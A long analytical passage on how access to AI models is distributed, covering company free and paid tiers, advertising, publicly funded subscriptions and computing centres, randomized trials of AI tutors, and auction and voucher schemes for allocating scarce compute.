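The best argument for leaving distribution to companies is that they already reach so many people. ChatGPT gives 1.2 billion people a week access to a recent model, which no public programme has done. This required no tax money, unlike the subscriptions that some governments now buy for their citizens. Companies can also distribute new models quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 in ChatGPT in October, subscribers started receiving their version on the 7th and free users started receiving theirs on the 8th.

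Charging several prices helps companies offer free access. A company that had to charge everyone the same would have to choose between a price that shuts out most of the world and one that doesn't pay for the chips. With tiers, it can earn its money from people who want more and still offer everyone else something. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) defends the company's unlimited free chats on the ground that "access shapes opportunity".

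For everyday questions, the free model may also be nearly as good. OpenAI tested its models on financial, medical and legal questions that call for factual detail. For every 100 answers with at least one factual error from the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model, Luna, gave about 38 and the $20 model, Sol, gave about 32. OpenAI ran the test itself, but it sells subscriptions, so it has little reason to overstate how good its free model is.

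### The case against

That result covers short factual answers, and the gap is wider for other tasks. Paying users get the strongest model and nearly all of the agents' time, and agents now do whole pieces of work. A freelance programmer who can't afford $100 a month competes with others who can. In much of the world even $20 is a lot of money, so the people with the strongest moral claim to a share are the most likely to have the weakest version. OpenAI responds that it keeps improving that version, which is true, but improving every version doesn't narrow the gap.

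Free users also can't refuse a change for the worse. One of OpenAI's safety tests checks whether a model avoids encouraging emotional dependence in users under 18. 华尔街见闻 reports that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.927 on this test and its replacement, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.734. Someone with a choice of models could have stayed with the older one. OpenAI also has protections for teenagers outside the model, so we can't judge from the scores alone how much worse off they are.

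Advertising raises a different worry, that an adviser whose income depends on sellers has a reason to steer people towards buying. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that they are labelled and kept separate from them. Gupta (2026), in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*, reports that OpenAI also says advertisers can't see users' chats or personal details, and that no ads appear beside sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

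If OpenAI keeps to these rules, a salad-dressing company can't pay to get into a recipe, but advertising could still influence how ChatGPT is designed. The ads already match the subject of the conversation, and a business that earns more when people chat for longer about things they might buy has reason to design its product to encourage that, even if it never alters a particular answer for an advertiser. The ads are also expanding beyond text. *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes plans to test ads with pictures in October, starting with people who were generating images. Outsiders would have to measure the answers themselves to know whether OpenAI keeps them separate from the ads.

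Anthropic's filing contains no advertising business, which shows that a large AI company can do without ads. Claude reaches far fewer people than ChatGPT, but ads can't explain ChatGPT's reach, because it had around a billion users before it showed its first ad. Ads may help pay to maintain that reach.

The last objection is that a company can reduce or withdraw what it offers. OpenAI tells free users in its FAQ that the default model and the limits can change. Paying customers face this risk too. In its filing, Anthropic lists changing usage limits and the retirement of older models among the things that could go wrong for its business customers. The companies can fairly reply that they can't promise a fixed amount of a service whose costs and supply change every month, and that dissatisfied customers can leave. There is real competition among free services. According to 凤凰网's *一觉醒来，面向12亿用户GPT-6直接免费，OpenAI成“豆包”了*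 (2026), GPT-6 Luna placed below small models from both DeepSeek and Anthropic in one ranking of general ability. Leaving helps less when the problem is a chip shortage, because rival companies are short of chips too.

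## Publicly funded access, and whether access helps people

Companies have little reason to serve people who will never pay or attract advertisers. Governments can fill some of that gap by buying subscriptions for their citizens, running computing centres that researchers and small firms share, or building their own model and offering it to everyone. All of this costs public money, so it matters whether access helps people. Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results.

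### Buying subscriptions

The quickest way for a public body to provide access is to buy existing AI products in bulk. In February 2025, California State University, a public system with 23 campuses, agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million for eighteen months of ChatGPT. The deal covered all of its roughly 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. That is about $33 per person, or less than $2 a month, when an individual Plus subscription cost $20 a month. In September 2025, Estonia began a national programme called AI Leap with about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades. The state shares the cost with private donors.

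Both programmes offer an account to everyone in a group the government has chosen, so neither has to choose between applicants. A student in Fresno, for example, gets ChatGPT through the university, while someone the same age who went straight to work in a warehouse gets the free tier.

A government that buys for half a million people, unlike a single subscriber, can bargain over price and privacy. But it has to bargain again when the contract ends, and by then teachers may have built their courses around the product. OpenAI has reason to offer a low first price, since some students will later buy their own subscriptions. This is a mild form of the supplier dependence that Dennis and colleagues warn about.

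### Shared computing centres

A subscription is little use to a scientist who wants to train a model. Governments run computing centres for this purpose and let people apply for time on them. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, gives two large examples: the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and the supercomputers of EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and European governments.

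The US National Science Foundation has run the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot since January 2024. Researchers and teachers based in the United States submit proposals, and reviewers award them time on government computers or credits that companies have donated. In 2023, a federal task force estimated that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic would pay xAI about that much in two months under the contract reported in June 2026.

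The EU's AI Factories are centres built around EuroHPC's supercomputers, with staff who help users get started. EuroHPC had chosen 19 of them by October 2025. Start-ups and other small firms can use them for free. Under the 2025 rules, the smallest requests are first come, first served, and firms that want more than 50,000 chip-hours have to compete on the merits of their projects. Renting that many hours on H100 chips would cost about $115,000 at the February 2026 price of $2.29 an hour. That much computing is useful to a small company but far too little to train a frontier model.

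CalCompute, a public computing cluster that California wants for researchers, start-ups and community groups, was still a plan in late 2026. In 2024, the governor vetoed the first bill that included it. A law of September 2025 revived the idea and required a group of experts to report on the design by January 1, 2027, but didn't fund any machines.

Computing time used by one project is unavailable to others, so every centre needs rules about who gets it. Garrido-Merchán draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed successfully for centuries. She found that these communities tended to have clear rules about who could use the resource, people who checked that the rules were followed, penalties that started small, and a way for users to help change the rules. Public computing centres usually have clear rules and check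 that users follow them. They are weaker at giving users a say in the rules, since officials and appointed reviewers decide what counts as a good project.

If computing time is allocated by expert review rather than sold, a graduate student with a good idea can get it ahead of a bank with more money. But writing a winning proposal takes skill, and established laboratories have had more practice at it.

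### A model that belongs to the public

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, wants the US government to pay for a model and offer it to everyone. He compares this public option to the postal service. Private companies would still sell their own models, but they would have to at least match the public one on price, quality and ethics. A public agency would also have to decide openly some questions that companies now decide privately, such as whether to train on copyrighted books and how to divide access when demand exceeds computing capacity.

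Switzerland has built something close to the model, but not the service. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus, including its weights, training code and an account of its training data, and nobody has to apply for it. The larger version has 70 billion weights, about a sixth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, so at two bytes per weight it needs two H100 chips, while Llama needs eleven. People without the hardware can use copies hosted by other organisations.

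Apertus was cheap by industry standards. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and the developers used about 15 trillion tokens. If an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, training took around 4.4 million chip-hours, which would cost about $10 million to rent. That excludes salaries and failed experiments, but leading models cost hundreds of millions. A rich country can afford a respectable model of its own. A public model at the frontier would cost far more, and the government would have to spend that again every year or so to keep up.

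Somebody also has to run the model. Computing for the average OpenAI user cost roughly $17 a year at the end of 2025, and at that rate serving 250 million Americans would cost a little over $4 billion a year. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), points out that an open licence doesn't solve that problem. According to the report, the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open software and data that serve development, had not yet certified any AI system.

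The gap a public option would fill is also less clear than it was in 2024. More than a billion people now use a recent model for free, so a government can't easily attract them with a lower price. It could offer a service with no advertisements, stronger privacy and rules that voters could change, but voters might not control it in practice. Schneier himself says that a public option needs stronger democratic institutions alongside it, and a government that runs the country's most popular adviser would be tempted to misuse that position.

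### OpenAI's "Right to AI"

The best-known promise of access for everybody comes from OpenAI. In August 2025, Chris Lehane, then its head of policy, set out the company's idea of a "Right to AI" in *To get AI right, it should be a right* (Lehane, 2025). He compares AI to electricity and clean water, and says nobody should be locked out of modern life because they can't afford it. He wants free tools to be widely available, AI lessons in schools, and rules that let people take their data to a rival service. He also wants governments to buy more AI and to approve power plants and data centres faster.

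Lehane promises "useful, free AI tools", but says the right doesn't mean "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". OpenAI kept this limit in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy ideas published in April 2026 that also includes a public wealth fund. The relevant passage, which Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, says that some systems may need controls for safety, and that taking part in the economy should depend on AI that is "useful, affordable, preserves people's privacy and expands their individual agency".

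Price, not safety, keeps ChatGPT's free users from Astra, though safety is a good reason to withhold a dangerous model from the general public. Something very like the free tier that OpenAI already runs would satisfy the right as OpenAI words it.

In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026) calls the April document marketing copy presented as policy. He says the section on the Right to AI begins with schools, libraries and poor communities, then moves directly to subsidies and lighter regulation for the energy supply that OpenAI needs. If governments subsidised access, some of the money would go to OpenAI. Gardels shares the suspicion but thinks the proposals should be considered seriously, because American politicians have produced nothing as ambitious.

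OpenAI has a financial interest in publicly funded access, but the public can still benefit from it. That interest is a reason to examine the details closely, not to reject the idea. A better test is how the company treats forms of public access that don't pay it.

CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, first appeared in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. Salvaggio points out that OpenAI opposed the bill and, after the legislature passed it, lobbied the governor to veto it. But most of the bill was about other things, including outside audits, safety procedures and whistleblower protections. Salvaggio acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected to the details, or to a state making such rules at all. So we can't conclude that OpenAI opposed the cluster itself, only that it didn't want the cluster enough to accept the rest of the bill.

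The company has since paid for some outside work on the idea. In *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI announced grants to 14 projects, worth $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its models. One grant went to a Brazilian mathematics institute, which will study what research institutions need besides access, such as engineers, training and local computing, before AI helps them make progress. It should report in 2027. The trials of AI tutors already provide a partial answer for education.

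### Three trials of AI tutors

Tutoring is a natural test for publicly funded access to AI. Good human tutors are among the most effective help a struggling pupil can get, but they often cost thousands of dollars a year per pupil, which most schools can't afford. Three trials randomly assigned some classes, grades or instructors to have an AI tutor and compared their students with the others. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial in Sierra Leone, Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) on one in Tennessee, and Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (October 2026) on one at the University of Maryland.

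Their results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Google | Oreopoulos and Low | Liu and colleagues |
| Students | 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes | Pupils behind in maths, in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
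| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Place of the tutor | Teachers planned lessons around it | A chat button during maths practice | An optional assistant on the course website |
| Use | 69% of pupils reached 12 hours | The median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever tried it |
| Effect (standard deviations) | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year | −0.37 in sections of the same course |

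In Sierra Leone, teachers introduced the topic, set pairs of pupils to work with Gemini on a shared tablet or computer, then led a discussion and summed up. Pupils used Guided Learning, a mode in which Gemini mostly responds with questions, and only 2% of its messages gave a direct solution. Teachers in both groups received the same one-day training, and an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 extra years of learning, a figure that is large partly because pupils in poorer countries typically progress slowly in a year.

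The estimate is also rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Because the other classes had their usual lessons, the trial can't separate Gemini's effect from that of the devices, the pair work and the teachers' planning. Google acknowledges this and says that the teachers mattered as much as the technology.

Pupils who were already good at maths gained more. The gain rose by about 0.2 for each standard deviation a pupil started above average. If the relationship is linear, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who started one below gained about 0.06. Google says that new classroom technology often widens gaps in this way, and suspects that weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers make it harder for the other pupils to benefit.

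The Tennessee pupils used Khan Academy, a website of maths exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which responds with guiding questions instead of answers. The pupils already had daily sessions for extra help with maths, and the trial changed what they did in those sessions. Those with Khan Academy practised on it for about half an hour a week. Their scores rose slightly, by about as much as other research would predict from the same practice without AI. In most schools the comparison pupils also used maths software, which makes this a harder test than the one in Sierra Leone.

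Oreopoulos and Low could see that the tutor added so little because pupils made little use of it. In the second year, 96% of pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so in only 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. Of the messages pupils sent, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only about one in seven contained a maths question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how much pupils used it.

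Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers a different figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, an effect of 0.14 for a pupil who took part for the whole second year. Khan Academy had no role in designing or running the trial. The figure is a fair estimate of what regular practice might do, though it would be too high if pupils who left the sessions kept some of the benefit. But it measures Khan Academy and Khanmigo together, so it isn't evidence that the AI was what worked.

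### The odd result from Maryland

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a University of Maryland trial of a study assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could draw on a course's own materials. The university's provost asked for the trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. Fifteen of the 30 instructors in the trial added it to their courses. Their students got lower final grades than the other instructors' students and did much less on the course website, where they took quizzes, handed in work and joined discussions. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college as for the others.

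Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts this apparently strong evidence against the assistant, because so few students used it. About 15% tried it, and about 40% of those had only one session. If these students accounted for the whole fall in grades, each would have dropped by about two standard deviations, roughly from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. Opening a chatbot once or twice couldn't plausibly cause a drop that large.

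Something else must explain most of the fall. Perhaps students took the official assistant as permission to use ChatGPT for everything. Chance is another possible explanation, since each group had only 15 instructors, who differ in how they teach and mark. Across all the courses, the loss was 0.29, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The trial gives little reason to think that the assistant harmed the students who used it, but it strongly suggests that most students will ignore an assistant that a university merely provides.

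It also provides little evidence about tutoring. Instructors could set the assistant to guide students towards an answer or simply to supply one, and only two had it set to guide students at the end of the term.

### Paying for access alone

The trials differ in country, age and subject, so nobody can say for certain which difference mattered most, but one conspicuous difference is how much the AI was used. In Sierra Leone, the teacher decided that the class would use Gemini on a given day. In Tennessee, pupils had to practise but did not have to use the tutor, and most usually didn't. In Maryland, everything was optional. Low use is common elsewhere too. LA School Report describes another American tutoring programme in which pupils averaged two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the planned hour.

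Making people use a tutor isn't enough if it does the work for them. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams taken without it. A version that gave hints did not have this effect. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports the most encouraging result from universities, a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, in courses where instructors had designed their own uses of AI.

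A government that only buys accounts is therefore likely to get something closer to Maryland's use than to Sierra Leone's. The low price per person can hide this. If only 15% of the people covered by California State University's contract had used their accounts, the $33 per person would have come to $220 per user. ChatGPT is popular, so the real share was probably much higher, but many of those users would have had the free tier anyway. Public money buys more new access where people have no device or connection, as in many of the world's poorest schools, but there it also has to pay for the tablets.

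Small gains can still be worth the money. The Tennessee programme cost about $15 a pupil a year, or around $250 for each standard deviation of progress. Human tutoring that costs $3,000 a year and raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations costs $10,000 on the same measure. The programme was cheap partly because it used existing sessions and staff, and a school might have got much the same result from the exercises without the AI.

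These are also trials of learning, and pupils learn less when they get answers too easily. A small firm that wants a contract translated needs only the translation, and a scientist who wins time at a public computing centre has usually planned how to use it. Access alone may help them much more than it helps a bored pupil. In schools, a ministry could pay the company only for pupils who use the tutor and spend the savings on training teachers to build lessons around it.

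## Auctions for scarce access

Public computing centres ask reviewers to decide whose work deserves time on scarce machines. An auction instead allocates that time according to users' bids, which also set the price.

### Five users and three jobs

Suppose a provider can run three jobs and five users each want one. A bank would pay up to $900, a drug laboratory $600, a game studio $300, a clinic $100 and a student $5. In a free lottery, each user has a three-in-five chance, so the expected total value of the jobs run is three-fifths of $1,905, or $1,143. Running the three most valuable jobs would yield $1,800, but the provider doesn't know which those are, and users would have reason to exaggerate if it asked.

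A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction gives users a reason to bid honestly. Everyone submits a sealed bid, the three highest bidders win, and each winner pays an amount equal to the loss that winning imposes on the other bidders. If the bank stayed away, the clinic could run a job worth $100 to it and nothing would change for anyone else, so the bank pays $100. The laboratory and the studio each keep the clinic out in the same way, so they also pay $100 each.

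A user's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so its best strategy is to bid what the job is worth. The studio's job, for example, is worth $300. If the studio bids only $150, it still pays the clinic's $100. But if the clinic had bid $200, the studio would have lost, when a bid of $300 would have won the job for $200. Bidding $700 changes the result only if the bid to beat is between $300 and $700, and then the studio pays more than the job is worth. Whatever the others bid, the studio can't do better than bidding $300. In an auction where winners pay their own bids, it would have to guess the clinic's bid and offer slightly more.

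### A place in the queue

AI providers usually face a long queue of small requests and have to decide which to answer first. Most offer two or three speeds at fixed prices, like the tiers that McDougall and Sankaralingam analyse. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which users bid for places in the queue instead.

A bid is what the user would pay to move a request from last place in the queue to first. Places in between are worth a proportional share. If a user bids 8 cents and three-quarters of the other requests end up behind hers, her place counts as worth 6 cents. The provider eventually answers every request, including those from users who bid nothing.

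Answering the highest bids first would waste a lot of computing. A model has to read a prompt before it can reply, and many prompts begin with the same text, such as thirty questions about one long article. The server can read the article once and keep the result in memory for all thirty. But that memory is small, and if unrelated requests arrive in between, the server may have to discard the result and read the article again. Harris and colleagues therefore keep requests with the same opening together. The group with the highest average bid goes first, and the same rule sets the order within each group.

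Suppose two requests about article A carry bids of $5 and $3, and three about article B carry bids of $8, $1 and $0. Group A goes first because its average bid is higher ($4, compared with $3 for group B), so the $8 request waits behind the $3 one. Requests in the five places, from front to back, count for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of their bids, so the queue is worth $11.50. Putting group B first would make it worth $10. Sorting the requests by bid alone would make it worth $13.50, but the server might have to read article B twice.

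Each user then pays

*p* = *h* − *o*

where *h* is the most the queue could be worth to the other users if this user had bid zero, and *o* is what it is worth to them in the order the auction chose. The $8 bidder pays only 25 cents, because her bid does no more than put her one place ahead of the $1 request. The $5 bidder pays $3, because without that bid the whole of group B would have gone first. The calculation leaves the user's requests in the queue with a bid of zero, since the provider still has to answer them.

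A user does best by bidding honestly. Her gain is the value of her place minus her payment *p*, which equals the value of her place plus *o*, the value of the other users' places, minus *h*. Her bid can't change *h*, so she gains most when the rest, the total value of the queue, is as large as possible. The auction maximises that total when she bids her true value.

Grouping loses at most half of the value that a free choice of order would give. Reversing any grouped order keeps the groups intact, and a request that had 30% of the queue behind it then has 70% behind it. The two orders together are therefore worth the sum of all the bids, so at least one of them is worth at least half that sum. No order, grouped or not, can be worth more than the full sum.

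Harris and colleagues tested the auction on an H100 chip running an open model with 32 billion weights and a queue of 1,024 requests. They compared it with a server that grouped requests the same way but ignored bids. When users' valuations were independent, the auction raised the total value of the queue by 12% to 18.6%. When only one group of similar requests had any bids, the gain reached about 100%. That is close to the maximum possible on this measure, because a random order already gives each request half its bid on average.

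The grouped auction's queue had about 80% of the measured value of a queue ordered purely by bid. But when prompts shared very long openings, the average wait for an answer to begin was 46 seconds in the grouped queue and 559 seconds in the pure-bid queue. The measure of value is based on places in the queue, not seconds, so it doesn't reflect this difference. If both queues moved at a steady rate, anyone more than a tenth of the way down the pure-bid queue would have waited longer than the last person in the grouped one.

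These gains come from invented valuations, drawn from a distribution in which a few users care far more about speed than the rest. The gain was smaller when valuations were closer together, and only 1% when the server sorted requests in batches of 32. Large batches take time to fill when traffic is light, so an auction of this kind is worth running only when there is a real queue.

A user with a fixed budget who bids their true valuations all morning may have no money left by the afternoon. Harris and colleagues designed an automatic bidder that multiplies all of a user's valuations by one fraction, which it lowers after spending above target and raises after spending below. If demand follows a stable pattern, the user's total loss compared with bidding with perfect hindsight grows only with the square root of the number of auctions, so four times as many auctions would double the total loss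 but halve the average loss per auction.

The automatic bidder leaves everyone else worse off. In simulations where half the users limited their spending this way, the queue was worth 7% to 9% less than with honest bids. A user who halves every bid to stretch a budget can fall behind people with less urgent requests but more to spend.

### What the provider gains

The VCG auction earns our provider $300. If the provider knew what the five users would pay, it could set a price of $600, sell two jobs for a total of $1,200 and leave the third machine idle. So a company that wants profit has reason to add a high minimum price, which would undo some of the efficiency that justifies the auction.

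The provider could also cheat. A fake bid of $299 from an invented sixth user would raise its income from $300 to $897, and the real bidders couldn't tell. Bidders can collude as well. If the winners paid the clinic $50 to stay out, the price would fall to the student's bid of $5, and the winners would save a total of $235 after paying the clinic. Harris and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

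Amazon's cloud business shows that a seller may prefer to avoid bidding. According to *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Zhu, 2026), Amazon began taking bids in 2009 for time on its idle computers, at a price that varied with supply. Researchers later found that an open market hadn't always set the early prices. Amazon eventually replaced the bidding with smoothed prices that it set itself.

Zhu proposes something similar for AI. Providers already sell slower service at a discount, but the discount doesn't change with how busy the chips are. In October 2026, the median price for slower service across one large marketplace was exactly half the standard price. Zhu would keep the standard price for users who need an answer now and change the price for patient users every 15 minutes. The most profitable price for patient users is midway between the standard price and the cost of the capacity. If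 the standard price is $10 and spare capacity costs almost nothing, they should pay about $5, as they do today. If capacity is so tight that it costs $6, they should pay $8.

In a simulated week with 512 chips, this pricing method raised profit by 7.4% over a fixed half price, and users who were willing to wait were also better off. The result depends on the simulated demand. A practical advantage over an auction is that users see a price and decide whether to accept it. People with little money can also pay less if they can wait, so a student who can run a job overnight doesn't have to outbid a bank for chips at midday.

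### Auctions of chip time

Companies that train models or run their own copies need whole machines for days or weeks. In July 2025, the trading company OneChronos and the auction designers Auctionomics announced plans for a market in this computing time. Auctionomics was co-founded by Paul Milgrom, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on auctions. Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* describes the main difficulty as defining what is for sale, because buyers think in tokens and sellers in clusters of chips available at certain times.

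Chip time is also hard to sell in small pieces. If a team needs eight machines in one data centre for the same two weeks but has to bid for each separately, it could win only four and have to pay for machines it may not be able to use. OneChronos specialises in auctions that handle such all-or-nothing bids, but it named no participants in its computing market, and it is unclear whether that market ever opened.

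Other companies have gone ahead with auctions. Compute Exchange told Upstarts Media that it had already held one in early 2025. Computable's *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026) invited sealed bids until July 31 for the use of H100 machines between August and the following January. Bidders stated how many machines they wanted, in which weeks and at what price. Winners paid what they bid, so bidders had reason to offer less than the machines were worth to them. Computable promised to publish the prices afterwards, which would help later bidders decide how much to offer.

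These markets appeal partly because they protect against price changes. The exchange operator CME planned to list futures on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips from October 5, 2026 (Dina, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, 2026). Three weeks after that date, the contracts were still a proposal, and American regulators had extended their review to November 9 (EconoTimes, *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity*, 2026). Each contract would represent 730 hours on one chip, or about a month. It would settle in cash, so a start-up that held one would get money if rents rose but would still have to find the chips.

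Auctionomics hopes that universities and start-ups will be able to lock in prices for computing power and resell what they don't use. That would help groups that already rent chips, but it would do little for clinics or students, who need a model that somebody else runs.

### Auctions in which providers bid

In a reverse auction, sellers compete to serve a buyer. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Test-Time Compute Games* because they think charging by the token encourages providers to use too much computing.

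In the paper's example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. One provider can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of 25 cents, or have its model reason for longer and reach 90% at a cost of $1. It charges 25% above cost either way. Its only rival is so much worse that the user will choose the first provider in both cases. The provider earns about 6 cents from the quick answer and 25 cents from the slow one, so it gives the slow one. It spends an extra 75 cents on computing for accuracy worth an extra 40 cents to the user. In experiments with open models, the market was up to 19% inefficient by the paper's measure.

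In the proposed auction, each provider bids a price and an expected quality, and the provider offering the best value wins. The first provider would now win with the quick answer, which creates $1.15 of value after costs. But in a standard second-price auction, the winner has to offer the user only as much value as its closest rival could, which is 50 cents here. The auction would stop the waste, but the provider would get all of the benefit. Its profit would rise from 25 cents to 65, while the user would get 50 cents of value, compared with 55 cents from the slow answer under ordinary pricing.

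*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) finds the same dependence on competition. It simulates a platform that sends a user's questions to different providers, grades the answers, and learns which providers meet a chosen standard. Those providers then bid for the work, and the platform pays the cheapest roughly what the next-cheapest would need to cover its costs. By the end of 70,000 questions, the platform was sending at least 96% of questions to the cheapest provider that met the standard.

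On graduate-level science questions, where two providers had similar costs, users paid 12% less than the list price. On school mathematics, where the winner was much cheaper than its rivals, they paid 37% more. These figures exclude questions the platform used to test providers. Including them, users paid 10% less for science and 51% more for mathematics. The providers' costs are assumptions based on list prices, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

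Reverse auctions can therefore make good but ordinary models cheaper. They help least with frontier models that nobody else can match, which are the models with the scarcest access. They also need a reliable way to grade answers, which exists for mathematics and much programming but not for advice about a divorce.

### Wealth and vouchers

Bids, like subscriptions, depend on wealth as well as need. The clinic's $100 may be all it can spare, even if the job would save a patient from a needless operation.

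One answer is to share the proceeds. If the provider divides the $300 from its auction equally, each user gets $60. The table shows how much each user would then gain, by their own valuation.

| User | Free lottery, on average | Auction | Auction with shared proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $540 | $800 | $860 |
| Laboratory | $360 | $500 | $560 |
| Studio | $180 | $200 | $260 |
| Clinic | $60 | $0 | $60 |
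| Student | $3 | $0 | $60 |

Nobody does worse than in the lottery, and the student does far better. But a company would have to give up its income, and $60 wouldn't get the clinic's job done. The clinic would also have a reason to bid $299, since that would raise the price and everyone's share. To avoid this, the money would have to come from a pool so large that no single auction affected it much.

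A voucher might help the clinic. If the clinic receives $250 that it can spend only on computing, it can add its own $100 and bid $350. It then outbids the studio, whose $300 becomes the highest losing bid and therefore the price. The clinic pays with its voucher and $50 in cash. The total value of the three jobs, measured by what the users themselves would pay, falls from $1,800 to $1,600. The voucher is therefore worthwhile only if the clinic's job does at least $200 more good, for patients and others, than the $100 the clinic could pay.

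The bank and the laboratory bear much of the cost, because their price triples. The provider gains, taking in $650 in cash instead of $300 even if it funds the voucher itself.

The voucher also has to be large enough to win. With a $150 voucher, the clinic would have bid $250 and lost, which would only have raised the winners' price to $250. The issuer therefore has to know roughly what competitors will bid. Because the voucher can't be spent on anything else, the clinic will bid $350 even if it would much rather have spent the money on a nurse, so its bid doesn't show how much it values computing. With cash, the clinic could choose for itself, but it may still buy too little computing if the job mainly benefits people who aren't its patients.

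### Uses with no paying customer

Some of the most useful work earns nothing for the person who does it. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, give the example of a question about how bacteria resist antibiotics. The answer could be enormously valuable to society but bring the questioner no income, so an auction would rank it below a question about getting more people to click on an advertisement, which pays at once.

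Honest bidding also requires users to know what an answer is worth. Litowitz and colleagues cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's paradox that you can't judge the value of information until you have it. They think this favours routine commercial work over research with uncertain results. A laboratory could bid the average value it expects, but somebody has to fund it through the projects that fail.

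Litowitz and colleagues also see defects in the alternatives. AI companies can change their terms of access quickly, but they answer to shareholders. Governments can pay for research that markets neglect, as they already do through science agencies. The team thinks some public allocation is probably necessary, but its estimate of future supply suggests that this needn't cover everything. At 2024 efficiency, the electricity that American AI might use in 2028 could power answers to about 2,200 short questions a day for everyone in the world. Long research jobs are much more likely than quick questions to need protection from commercial bidders.

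A provider can protect users like the clinic by reserving capacity. If it sets aside one of its three places for the clinic and auctions the other two, the bank and the laboratory win and pay $300 each. This serves the same three users as the $250 voucher, but the two methods can give different results when demand changes. If the studio's job were worth $400 tomorrow, the clinic would be outbid even with its voucher, but it would keep a reserved place. If the clinic had no work tomorrow, its voucher would go unused and the studio could take the place, whereas a reserved machine might sit idle while the studio waited.

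The EU instead limits how much access money can buy. *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop, 2026) describes the rules for the computers the EU funds through EuroHPC. Commercial users can pay to skip review, but only for up to 20% of the EU's share of a machine's time. Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop also held a workshop on access to a new quantum computer in the Netherlands. Many participants accepted paid use as far as it benefited people who don't pay, for example by funding improvements to the machine. Others wanted to make as much money as possible while quantum computers are scarce.

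Someone has to decide which uses deserve reserved capacity, so reserving it brings back the reviewers an auction was meant to replace. Participants in the workshop also worried that if research gets priority, companies will describe their work as research.

### Buying to keep others out

Bidders can also gain from a competitor's loss. Suppose a rival of the game studio joins the auction. It has no job to run, but it would lose $350 in sales if the studio's game came out on time. It bids $350, wins, pays $300 and leaves the machine idle. The provider then runs two jobs instead of three, and the studio's customers get their game late. By the auction's measure this is still efficient, because $350 is more than $300.

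A rule that unused capacity returns to the pool would stop the rival from buying a slot and leaving it idle, but the rival could run a meaningless job instead. A cap on purchases works better against a company that tries to buy most of the supply, but it wouldn't help here because the rival needs only one slot. A cap also blocks honest demand. If the bank had another job worth $500, a limit of one slot per bidder would give that slot to the studio's $300 job and lose $200 of value. A cap also works only if the provider can identify its customers, since a company could bid through several accounts.

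The risk that a buyer will shut out a competitor depends on what is for sale. Keeping a competitor out of a nightly queue is expensive because the buyer must win every night, and the competitor can still go to another provider. Leasing most of a region's chips for two years is a more plausible way to exclude someone. Caps therefore make more sense for long leases, and for auctioned permits to build computing capacity, than for individual requests.

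### Bids from dangerous users

Under VCG pricing, a winner pays for the losses it imposes on other bidders, but not for harm to people outside the auction. If a criminal gang expects to make $1,000 by using a model to break into a hospital's computers, it can truthfully bid that amount. It will outbid the bank and pay only the studio's $300, which is $600 less than the bank's valuation. The hospital's patients aren't bidding, so the harm to them doesn't affect the result.

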